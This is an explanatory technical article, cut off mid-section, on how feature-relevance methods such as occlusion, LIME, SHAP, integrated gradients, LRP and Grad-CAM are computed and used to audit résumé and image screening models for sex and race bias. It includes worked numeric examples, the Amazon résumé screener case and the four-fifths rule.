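# Using feature-relevance explanations to audit vision and text models for bias in hiring and other high-stakes screening

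## Automated screening, protected attributes and proxies

Feature-relevance explanations break down a machine-learning model's output into contributions from the parts of its input. They assign a relevance score, which many papers call an attribution, to each word of a résumé or each pixel or region of a photograph. A large positive or negative score means that, according to the method, the word or region strongly pushed the output up or down. Auditors use these scores to look for bias. For example, if the word "women's" has a large negative score in a model that ranks job applicants, auditors should find out why. The same technique works on models that screen borrowers, tenants or patients, but hiring is a natural test case because US regulators have had a numerical benchmark for discrimination in hiring since 1978.

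### What a screening model takes in and puts out

*What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2020) describes hiring as a funnel that narrows the pool of applicants through sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection, with some form of automation at every stage. The data include résumés, online application forms, professional network profiles (often with a photograph) and recorded interviews. Pymetrics, one of the vendors in the study, had candidates play computer games and derived cognitive, social and emotional traits from their play. HireVue, another, recorded video interviews and extracted indicators from the sound and the picture. Pymetrics trained its model on the game results of top performers in each role, and HireVue also compared candidates with existing employees.

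A screening tool reduces an application to a much shorter output. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which implements a city law on automated hiring tools, lists the usual forms: a score, a tag, a recommendation or a ranking. Write x for an application and f(x) for its score. An employer with a fixed cut-off t interviews the applicant when f(x) ≥ t. An employer with five interview slots takes the five highest scores, so the cut-off depends on who else applied. The city's rule covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, weights that output more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A tool that only sorts résumés early on, long before the final hiring decision, still needs an audit.

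### Protected attributes, proxies and reliance

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, race, age or disability. A résumé may state none of these, but it will almost certainly contain proxies, which are unprotected features that carry information about a protected attribute. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) gives zip code as an example of a proxy for race, length of credit history for age, and university attended for gender. Proxies vary greatly in strength. A degree from a women's college is nearly conclusive evidence of the applicant's sex, while a turn of phrase is only weak evidence.

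A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest of the input fixed, can change the output. In symbols, f relies on feature j if there are two inputs x and x′ that differ only in j and f(x) ≠ f(x′). Reliance is a property of the model, not the applicants, so a résumé can contain many proxies that a given model ignores. The definition can't be applied directly to sex, because an auditor can't change an applicant's sex while holding their career fixed. A substitution test instead changes a signal of sex, by scoring two applications that differ only in that signal, such as the name at the top.

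### Amazon's résumé screener

The best-known case of a model using proxies is a hiring tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on the accounts of five people familiar with the effort. From 2014, an Amazon team built programs that rated applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. It trained the models on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

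By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants shared, such as the ability to write code in various languages. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms it had found. According to Dastin's sources, this did not rule out the models sorting candidates in some other discriminatory way, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

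The story has limits as evidence. The sources were anonymous, the detail about verbs came from only one of them, and Dastin does not say how large any penalty was. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

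Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, that a tool which looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. For example, suppose 800 men and 200 women, all equally qualified, applied to a company, which hired 30% of the men (240) and 10% of the women (20). An engineer deletes the sex field and trains a model to predict, from the words on a résumé, whether the company hired the applicant. The word "women's" appears on 50 of the women's résumés and none of the men's. If the word itself made no difference to recruiters, the company would have hired 5 of those 50 applicants (10%) and 255 of the other 950 (about 27%). A model that fits this history well will lower a résumé's score for containing the word.

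Now the engineer neutralises "women's" too. Say the word "executed" appears on 400 of the men's résumés and 20 of the women's, and again made no difference to recruiters. The company hired 122 of the 420 people who used it (29%) and 138 of the 580 who did not (24%), so the verb earns a bonus. The general formula, for any word Z that recruiters themselves ignored, is

P(hired | Z) = 0.30 × P(man | Z) + 0.10 × P(woman | Z).

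Any word that shifts the odds on the applicant's sex therefore shifts the predicted chance of a job. Deleting the sex field removes one source of that information, and deleting "women's" removes another, but Amazon's models had some 50,000 terms to draw on. (HireVue's published approach was to remove indicators that had an adverse effect on protected groups. That is a better idea than deleting words somebody happens to notice, since it starts from effects.)

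Proxies are harder to spot than protected attributes, even with an explanation. Goyal and colleagues tested this by adding either a gender or a university to real applicant profiles from a lending website, then training models to be biased against women or against graduates of women's colleges. Participants saw the model's prediction and, in some conditions, a chart of how much each feature had contributed to it, then predicted whether each applicant would repay on time. The charts helped people notice unfairness when the feature was gender, but not when it was the university. In both cases, people who saw the charts agreed with the biased predictions more often. Participants were better at recognizing the university bias when they were told both that the model was biased and how strongly each university was associated with women. These were laypeople judging loans, and a professional auditor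 would presumably do better. But a reader who doesn't know that a university admits only women would learn little from seeing "university: −0.2" on a chart.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

There is another way to look for discrimination, which ignores the words and counts the results. A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

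impact ratio of group a = P(selected | a) / max over groups b of P(selected | b).

When every group's ratio is 1, the model satisfies statistical parity, the term used in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) and in most of the fairness literature.

The four-fifths rule sets a threshold for this ratio. It comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which are part of the regulations of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). If the selection rate for a racial, ethnic or sex group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal enforcement agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's rule includes a worked example of impact ratios for a résumé-screening tool, and three rows from that example show how the threshold works.

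| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

White men have the highest selection rate, so the threshold is 0.8 × 52.2%, or about 41.7%. The rate for Black men is above it and the rate for Native American women is below it, but one selection could have changed either result. With one fewer Black man selected, their ratio would have been 0.797, and with one more Native American woman selected, theirs would have been 0.90. Under the guidelines, a gap that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant may not amount to adverse impact, while a gap smaller than one-fifth may do so if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The city's rule also lets an auditor leave a category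 out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, and Native American women, at 17 of 2,571 people, are well under that.

For tools that produce a score and no decision, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection instead uses a scoring rate, which is the share of a group scoring above the median of the whole sample. In its example of a tool that rates "culture fit", the ratio of women's scoring rate to men's is 0.82, which looks tolerable. Splitting the same applicants by sex and race together gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, though there were only twelve of them. Age and disability appear in none of these tables. The federal guidelines leave both to other statutes, and the city's rule covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

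In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC guidelines containing the federal threshold are unconstitutional, and in December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The impact ratio does not depend on the federal text, because New York City's rule defines it separately.

### Who audits, and with what access

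An auditor can calculate impact ratios without access to the model. In New York, the auditor uses records of past applicants that the vendor or employer provides. The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in a company that did. Investigating what produced the ratios requires more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into levels, which apply to a résumé screener roughly as follows.

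| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choosing | Substitution tests; deleting a word and scoring again |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or neuron activations | Finer measurement of how an edit moves the model |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain | Relevance scores that need gradients; study of internal mechanisms |
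| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, source code, internal test results | Tracing a bias to its origin in the data |

Outside-the-box access supplements the other kinds of access rather than ranking above them. An auditor could have Amazon's ten years of résumés without being able to run the model, or the reverse.

Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, and the results are certain to match how that system behaves. Casper and colleagues consider this access insufficient. There are too many possible inputs to try, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thought of, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Both positions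 can be right, because a black-box result is solid evidence about the inputs the auditor tried but not about the rest. Explanations may fill that gap, but unlike a plain record of outputs, they can be wrong about the model.

Outsiders have often had less than black-box access. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues worked from company white papers, patents and marketing material, plus source code in one case, and could not obtain the trained models. Much of the evidence they found came from the vendors themselves. For example, Pymetrics reported in its patent that its final score showed no statistically significant differences by age, gender or race, based on data from its own customers.

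### Three questions an audit can ask

People who ask whether a screening model is biased may have any of these in mind:

1. Does the model use the protected attribute, either directly or through a proxy?
2. Does it treat groups unequally, in the sense of selecting them at different rates?
3. Would its decision about an applicant change under a trivial edit, such as a synonym, a typing error or a slightly darker photograph?

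A model can use sex and still select men and women at equal rates. Suppose it deducts points for the word "women's" and adds points for another word that women use more often than men. The two effects may cancel across the pool, so that every impact ratio looks acceptable, but a woman who uses only the penalised word loses her interview. Popoola and Sheppard call a model procedurally biased when it reasons differently about different groups, and they point out that such a model can still pass every standard test of outcomes. Under the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies did not usually expect an employer to examine the parts of a selection process if the process as a whole showed no adverse impact.

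If a model selects groups at rates that differ by more than chance would explain, it must be using some feature that is distributed differently between them. That feature is a proxy in the broad sense. But it may be a licence that the job requires and that more men than women hold, in which case swapping the name on the application would not change the result. The guidelines therefore called for validation, which is evidence that the selection procedure measures something relevant to job performance. Neither an impact ratio nor a relevance score can provide that evidence.

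Robustness is a separate issue from discrimination. A decision is robust if it stays the same under every input change smaller than a stated size. An applicant who scores 0.701 against a cut-off of 0.700 may lose an interview by writing "managed" instead of "led". That is arbitrary, but it is not sex discrimination if such edits gain and lose interviews as often for men as for women. A robust model can also be unfair. If its preference for men is spread thinly over several hundred words, an auditor who edits any one of them may not change any decision.

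## How relevance scores are computed for text and images

An auditor can get a relevance score by removing part of an input and scoring the rest, by measuring the slope of the model's output, or by tracing the output back through the model's layers. These approaches can disagree even on a model small enough to check by hand. Take a résumé scorer with two inputs:

f = 4a − 3aw

Here a = 1 if the résumé shows relevant experience and w = 1 if it contains the word "women's". Otherwise each is 0. The model outputs 4 for a résumé with experience, or 1 if it also contains the word. It outputs 0 for any résumé without experience. This applicant's résumé has both, so a = w = 1 and the output is 1. The word's relevance score ranges from −3 to −1.5, depending on the method.

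### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature i and records the change in the output:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

The auditor deletes a word from a text or replaces it with a neutral symbol, and covers one patch of a photograph at a time. The method also applies to video. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that judged people from short video blogs. Its developers masked parts of the picture and bands of the sound and measured how the predictions changed.

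In the example, deleting "women's" raises the score from 1 to 4, so its relevance is 1 − 4 = −3. Deleting the experience lowers the score from 1 to 0, so its relevance is 1 − 0 = 1. The two relevance scores add up to −2, although the output is 1. The penalty applies only when both features are present. Removing either one removes the whole penalty, so occlusion counts it twice.

A non-zero occlusion score proves reliance in the sense defined above, but a score of zero doesn't prove that the scorer ignores the feature. Suppose another scorer deducts 3 points in total from any résumé that contains "women's", "sorority", or both. If a résumé contains both words, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so each word gets an occlusion score of 0.

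### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It removes features in many combinations and fits a simple formula to the results:

1. List the words of the résumé, or divide the photograph into "super-pixels", which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted or super-pixels greyed out, and run the model on every copy.
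3. Give each copy z a weight that falls with its distance D from the original: π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²).
4. Find the linear formula g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … that minimises the weighted squared error, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))². Each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is still present and 0 if not. Only a limited number of coefficients may differ from zero, so that a person can read the result.

The coefficient φᵢ is the relevance score of feature i. In the example, only four versions of the résumé exist, so sampling is unnecessary. If the original has weight 1, the two versions with one feature missing have weight 1/2 each, and the blank version has weight 1/4, the best fit is g = 4/3 + 2a − 2w. The word's relevance score is therefore −2.

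That number depends on σ, the width of the weighting, which whoever runs LIME has to choose. If σ is very small, the blank version hardly counts, and the word's score approaches −3. If σ is very large, all four versions count equally and the score is −1.5. The fitted formula also gives 4/3 for the applicant's résumé, when the true score is 1, because no linear formula can reproduce a penalty that applies only when two features occur together.

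Another weakness, noted by Ribeiro and colleagues, is that the parts an auditor switches on and off may be the wrong ones. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no single super-pixel explains the label. A hiring model that reacts to the overall brightness of a portrait would be hard to catch for the same reason.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change it makes on joining. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over every possible order. With n features in the full set F, this is

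φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The scorer has only two orders, starting from a blank résumé with a score of 0:

| Order of joining | Credit to experience | Credit to "women's" |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, then the word | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| The word, then experience | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | −1.5 |

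The two averages add up to 1, which is the output. Shapley values also handle the "sorority" example better than occlusion does. The word added first gets the whole penalty of 3, so each word averages −1.5 instead of the 0 it gets from occlusion.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, unified several earlier methods in a framework they named SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that take the form of a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the output (local accuracy). A missing feature gets a score of 0 (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of which other features are present, its score doesn't fall (consistency).

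Most models can't run with some of their inputs missing, so SHAP uses the model's average output given the features in S as v(S). The scores then add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output, as *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes. The section on proxies covers the problem of how to take the average given S when features are correlated.

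The exact calculation needs about 2ⁿ sets of features, as *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) notes. That is roughly a million for a text of 20 words, and out of the question for a whole résumé. Kernel SHAP, the approximation that Lundberg and Lee proposed, runs the model on a sample of the sets. It then fits a linear formula as LIME does, but with a different weight for a copy that keeps k of the n features:

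π = (n − 1) / [ (n choose k) × k × (n − k) ]

The weight is infinite for the complete résumé and the blank one, so the formula must match the model exactly at both. In the example, this means φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The other two versions have equal weights, and the best fit again gives the word a score of −1.5. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), LIME's usual weights and the Shapley weights divide non-linear effects quite differently, as they do here.

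### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input. A neural network's software already computes gradients for training, so an auditor with access to the network can get them cheaply. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the example, ∂f/∂w = −3a = −3 and ∂f/∂a = 4 − 3w = 1, so the word's score is −3 and the score for experience is 1. These match the occlusion scores only because f is linear in each input when the other is held fixed.

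Gradient times input can miss a feature's contribution when a model's output levels off, because it uses the slope at a single point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input gives x no relevance, even though x accounts for the entire output. If a screening score levels off near its maximum, the method would likewise give little or no relevance to the features that raised the score most.

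Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes on the way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

From a baseline of a = w = 0, both inputs rise together to 1, so a = w = α along the path. The slope with respect to w is −3α, which integrates to a score of −1.5. The slope with respect to a is 4 − 3α, which integrates to a score of 2.5. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) = 1 − 0 = 1, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

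Software approximates the integral with a sum over equal steps, usually 20 to 300. With 20 steps, the word scores −1.575 and experience scores 2.425, which add up to 0.85 instead of 1. With 300 steps, the total is 0.99. An auditor who sees a large gap between the total and f(x) − f(x′) should use more steps.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on this scorer, but they often differ on others. Suppose an applicant's score is the lower of two ratings, min(x₁, x₂), and the ratings are 1 and 3. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first rating because it is the lower one at every point on the path. Shapley values give each rating half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

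Integrated gradients was originally argued to be the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness from other sets of assumptions. Such a proof shows that a method follows from certain principles, but an auditor may have no reason to want those particular principles.

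### What −3 and −1.5 mean

| Method | Experience | "women's" | What the word's score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | −3 | The effect of having the word on this résumé |
| Gradient × input | 1 | −3 | The slope at this résumé, extended in a straight line to w = 0 |
| LIME (weights as above) | 2 | −2 | The word's typical effect across similar résumés |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | −1.5 | The word's average effect over all orders of building the résumé from a blank |
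| Integrated gradients | 2.5 | −1.5 | The word's effect as both features rise together from zero |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. Suppose the cut-off for an interview is 3. The applicant scored 1 but would have scored 4 without the word, enough for an interview. Someone who mistook −1.5 for the word's full effect on the score would expect 2.5 without it and wrongly conclude that the applicant would have failed anyway. The −1.5 is the word's share of the difference in score between this résumé and a blank one, with the joint penalty split equally between the word and the experience. To determine what would have happened to this applicant without the word, the auditor needs −3, which is the actual score minus the score without the word.

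### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through a neural network to divide its output among the input words or pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the network's output, f(x). LRP divides this relevance among the neurons that feed into the output neuron, then repeats the process layer by layer until it reaches the input. The total relevance is meant to stay the same in every layer, which is called the conservation principle.

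Many sharing rules satisfy this principle, and the basic one is the epsilon rule. Neuron j receives a contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ from each input i, and these add up to zⱼ, together with any constant (or "bias") the neuron has. The relevance of input i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) ] × Rⱼ,

where ε is a small positive number. Take a single neuron with inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and no bias. The contributions are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × (−1) = −2, so the output is 1. With relevance 1 to share and a negligible ε, the first input gets (3/1) × 1 = 3 and the second gets (−2/1) × 1 = −2. The shares add up to 1. The second input gets a negative share because it pushed against the overall result. Occlusion, gradient times input and Shapley values with a baseline of zero all give 3 and −2 as well, since a plain weighted sum has no joint effects to argue over.

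The ε keeps relevance shares from becoming very large when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. If the contributions are 3 and −2.98, then z = 0.02, and a neuron with relevance 1 would pass on shares of 150 and −149. Setting ε = 0.1 reduces these to 25 and −24.8, but they then add up to only 0.17, and the rest of the relevance is lost.

LRP scores depend on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. If a and w are always 0 or 1, replacing the product aw in the scorer with ReLU(a + w − 1) leaves the output unchanged for every résumé. The epsilon rule then gives −3 to the word, 1 to experience and 3 to the bias, whereas a version of LRP that splits products equally gives the word −1.5 in the original scorer. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two networks that agree on all inputs, including fractional ones, but get different LRP scores. Two vendors could therefore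 sell tools that rate every applicant identically but produce different explanations for the same applicant.

### Grad-CAM for images

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed Grad-CAM, which they presented in *Grad-CAM* (2016), for convolutional networks. These networks scan an image with small filters, and each filter k produces a feature map Aₖ showing where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last set of feature maps, where the patterns are most like recognisable objects. It averages the gradient of the chosen output y over all Z positions p in each map to get a weight, then adds up the weighted maps:

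αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂y/∂Aₖ(p)

L(p) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAₖ(p) )

The result is a coarse heatmap of the regions that support the output. For the networks in the original paper, it has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 portrait. This may be enough to distinguish a face from the wall behind it, but probably not an earring from an ear.

The ReLU in the formula also discards all negative evidence. Suppose two maps have weights 0.5 and −1.5, and their values at some position are 2 and 1. The weighted sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so Grad-CAM shows 0. If a headscarf lowers an applicant's score, the heatmap for "invite" can therefore leave it blank, as if it had no effect. The auditor would have to explain the negated score, −y, to see the effect.

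### Attention weights and LRP in transformers

Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its attention layers update each token by mixing in information from others:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

Q, K and V are three sets of numbers that the layer computes from the tokens, and d is the length of each list in K. The softmax function turns each row of A into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights show how much of each token goes into the mix, but they fall short as relevance scores because they have no sign. A weight of 0.3 on "women's" could mean that the word helped the applicant or harmed them. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) add in *AttnLRP* that the weights are not specific to one output and do not account for the rest of the network,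 including the feed-forward layers, where researchers have found factual knowledge. Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers but has the same problems. Weighting attention by gradients makes it specific to one output, though the version that Achtibat and colleagues tested still discards the evidence against that output.

LRP needs extra rules for transformers, because the epsilon rule doesn't cover softmax, products of two computed quantities, or the normalisation layers that rescale each token's numbers. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons simple gradient explanations were unreliable. It treated the attention weights and the rescaling factors as constants, so that no relevance passes through them. Achtibat and colleagues kept this approach for normalisation but let relevance flow through the attention weights. When two computed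 quantities are multiplied, they split the relevance equally between the two factors.

Splitting the scorer's penalty, −3aw, equally between a and w gives the word −1.5 and experience 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, the same as Shapley values. If w were an attention weight and LRP treated it as a constant, the whole penalty would go to a. The word would then get 0 and experience 1, so the explanation would hide the scorer's bias.

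Other variants fix other omissions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations skipped the feed-forward blocks. *Revisiting LRP* found that existing versions broke the conservation principle by leaving out the positional encoding, which marks each token's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that the software records when it runs the model, aiming to make it work on any architecture. An audit report should therefore name the LRP variant used to compute its scores.

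### Choosing a baseline

Every relevance score above compares the application with a baseline. Occlusion uses the same résumé without the word. Integrated gradients often uses a black image or, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent each token. SHAP uses the average applicant. Lundberg and Lee observe that LRP has an implicit baseline of zero.

Changing the baseline changes the scores. When the baseline is an experienced applicant whose résumé lacks the word (a = 1, w = 0), both Shapley values and integrated gradients give "women's" a score of −3 and experience a score of 0. When the baseline is the average of a pool in which half the applicants have experience and one in ten, independently, uses the word, the average output is 1.85, and the Shapley values are −2.025 for the word and 1.175 for experience. Someone who wants the word's score to look milder can choose the blank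 résumé as the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. A black image usually qualifies, but integrated gradients multiply each pixel's accumulated slope by its distance from the baseline, so a black pixel always scores 0 and a dark one tends to score low. An auditor checking whether a model reacts to dark skin or hair in portraits should therefore try other baselines too. For text, an all-zero token list doesn't correspond to anything a person could submit, although the same researchers found that it worked well as a baseline.

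### Signed scores, absolute scores and whole datasets

The sign of a relevance score shows whether a feature counts for or against the output the auditor is explaining. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes how LRP gives each word a separate score for every possible class. A word that counts for "reject" would normally count against "interview". Heatmaps usually show one sign in red and the other in blue. They may also be rescaled to run from −1 to 1, as in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, and the colours then no longer show which of two images had the stronger effect.

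Signs can also disappear when software combines scores. Gradient methods score each of the numbers that represent a token, and the auditor has to combine these scores into one. If a token had only two such numbers, with scores of 0.6 and −0.8, the mean would be −0.1, which makes the token look unimportant. The L2 norm (the length of the vector of scores) would be 1, which makes the token look important but drops the sign. When a text contains several words that reveal the same protected attribute, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) keeps the score with the largest absolute value, including its sign.

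These scores are all local, meaning each explains one application. A global score summarises many local scores, most often as the mean of their absolute values. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this definition with LRP. For 1,000 applicants with the same mix as the pool above, Shapley values computed against a blank résumé give the word "women's" a score of −1.5 for the 50 applicants who have both the word and experience, and 0 for everyone else. Its mean absolute score is 0.075, compared with 1.925 for experience, so it would rank far down a list of features. Yet each of those 50 applicants lost 3 of their 4 points because of the word. Averaging over only the 100 résumés that contain the word gives −0.75, which is harder to overlook.

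A signed mean can be even worse, because positive and negative scores can cancel. When the baseline is the average applicant, the absence of the word gets a small positive score. Experienced applicants with the word get −2.025 and those without it get +0.225. The second group is nine times as large, so the scores cancel exactly. The same happens among inexperienced applicants, so the signed mean over the whole pool is zero, while the mean absolute score is 0.27.

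Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a compromise between relying on a single average and reading every explanation. Their procedure computes each word's global importance as the square root of its summed absolute scores, then picks a small set of documents that together contain as many important words as possible, for a person to read in full. Images need an additional step because the same position may show a cheek in one portrait and a curtain in the next. An auditor has to label regions such as face, hair and background before averaging scores across images.

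### Access and cost

Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP need only black-box access to the model, while the other methods need its internals. Wang and colleagues timed several of these methods on 200 online comments, using two language models: BERT, which is small, and Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters.

| Method | Access | Work for one input | Seconds per text, BERT | Seconds per text, Qwen3-4B |
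|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs | One run per word or patch, plus one | 0.330 | 4.204 |
| LIME | Outputs | Often thousands of runs | not timed | not timed |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | One run per sampled set of features | 0.138 | 1.374 |
| Attention weights | Internals | One run | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| Gradient × input | Internals | One run forwards, one backwards | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients | Internals | Typically 20 to 300 runs forwards and backwards | 0.064 | 1.784 |
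| LRP | Internals, with altered backward rules | One run forwards, one backwards | not timed | not timed |
| Grad-CAM | Internals | One run forwards, part of one backwards | images only | images only |

Integrated gradients also needed about 102 gigabytes of memory on Qwen3-4B, compared with 20 for gradient times input. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took under 3 seconds to explain a prediction from a simpler kind of model, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, and about 10 minutes for an image network.

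At the speeds in the table, explaining 10,000 texts with Qwen3-4B would take about 40 minutes with gradient times input and nearly 12 hours with occlusion. Occlusion would take longer on résumés, because they are longer than most online comments and each added word requires more runs, but it would still be practical for an annual audit. Outside auditors face a bigger obstacle when a tool returns only "interview" or "reject". Deleting a word then changes the output only if it pushes the applicant across the cut-off, so most words get an occlusion score of 0 even when they affected the hidden score.

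## Testing whether a text model relies on a protected attribute

Relevance scores can help an auditor search thousands of applications for those where a word that reveals the applicant's sex or race may have affected the output. A substitution test can then show whether the group itself made a difference. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. List the identity words, such as names, pronouns, titles like "Mrs" and phrases like "women's chess club".
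2. Compute the relevance scores for each application and keep those of the listed words.
3. Combine them into one number per application, and average these numbers by group.
4. Flag the applications with the largest numbers.
5. Run a substitution test on every flagged application, and on a random sample of the others to see what the flags missed.

The word list limits the rest of the test. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) describes building lists by training a simple classifier to recognise online comments about a group, then taking its 20 most predictive words and removing irrelevant ones by hand. The paper stresses that these lists are incomplete. A listed word may also have another meaning. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) points out that demographic terms in European Court of Human Rights cases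 are often legal concepts. A keyword search may therefore miss cases that involve a group and flag others that don't.

Averaging absolute relevance scores can hide the direction of a bias. In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) used LIME to explain a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they averaged the absolute scores, sex appeared to matter about equally for men and women. The signed averages showed that sex raised men's chances of a high-income prediction and lowered women's.

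### Starting without a word list

An auditor can also compute relevance first and look for suspicious words among those with high relevance scores. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, tried this on résumé scorers they had deliberately biased by training them on synthetic profiles, each with a short biography, and target scores that penalised women. The scorers had no gender field, but they learned the penalty from the text. When BERT processed the biographies, men made up 69.4% of the top 500 candidates, compared with 48.6% when the training scores were unbiased.

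The researchers used integrated gradients to find the 20 most relevant tokens in each résumé, then listed the 30 most frequent of these tokens separately for men and women in each of four job sectors. The most obvious were words related to the job, but the lists also contained gendered words, and the women's lists for some sectors included "children", "family" and "husband". "Children" is a natural word in a teacher's biography, but it was missing from the men's list for education.

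Peña and colleagues masked the suspicious words and the names, then retrained the scorer on the same biased targets. Women's share of the top 500 rose from 30.6% to 49.2%. With RoBERTa, a similar language model, it rose from 33% to 51%. The masked words and names therefore carried most of the information the scorer needed to penalise women. The experiment can't show that "husband" alone did any harm, because the researchers masked everything at once. They also retrained the scorer, so an auditor would still have to change the words and rerun the original scorer to test whether it relied on them.

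### Deleting a name and swapping it

Let f(A) be an applicant's score with a name from group A, f(B) the score with a name from group B, and f(0) the score with no name. Deleting the name measures f(A) − f(0), which is its occlusion score. Swapping it measures

f(A) − f(B) = [f(A) − f(0)] − [f(B) − f(0)],

which is the difference between two occlusion scores. Either quantity can be large when the other is small, as in these two invented scorers:

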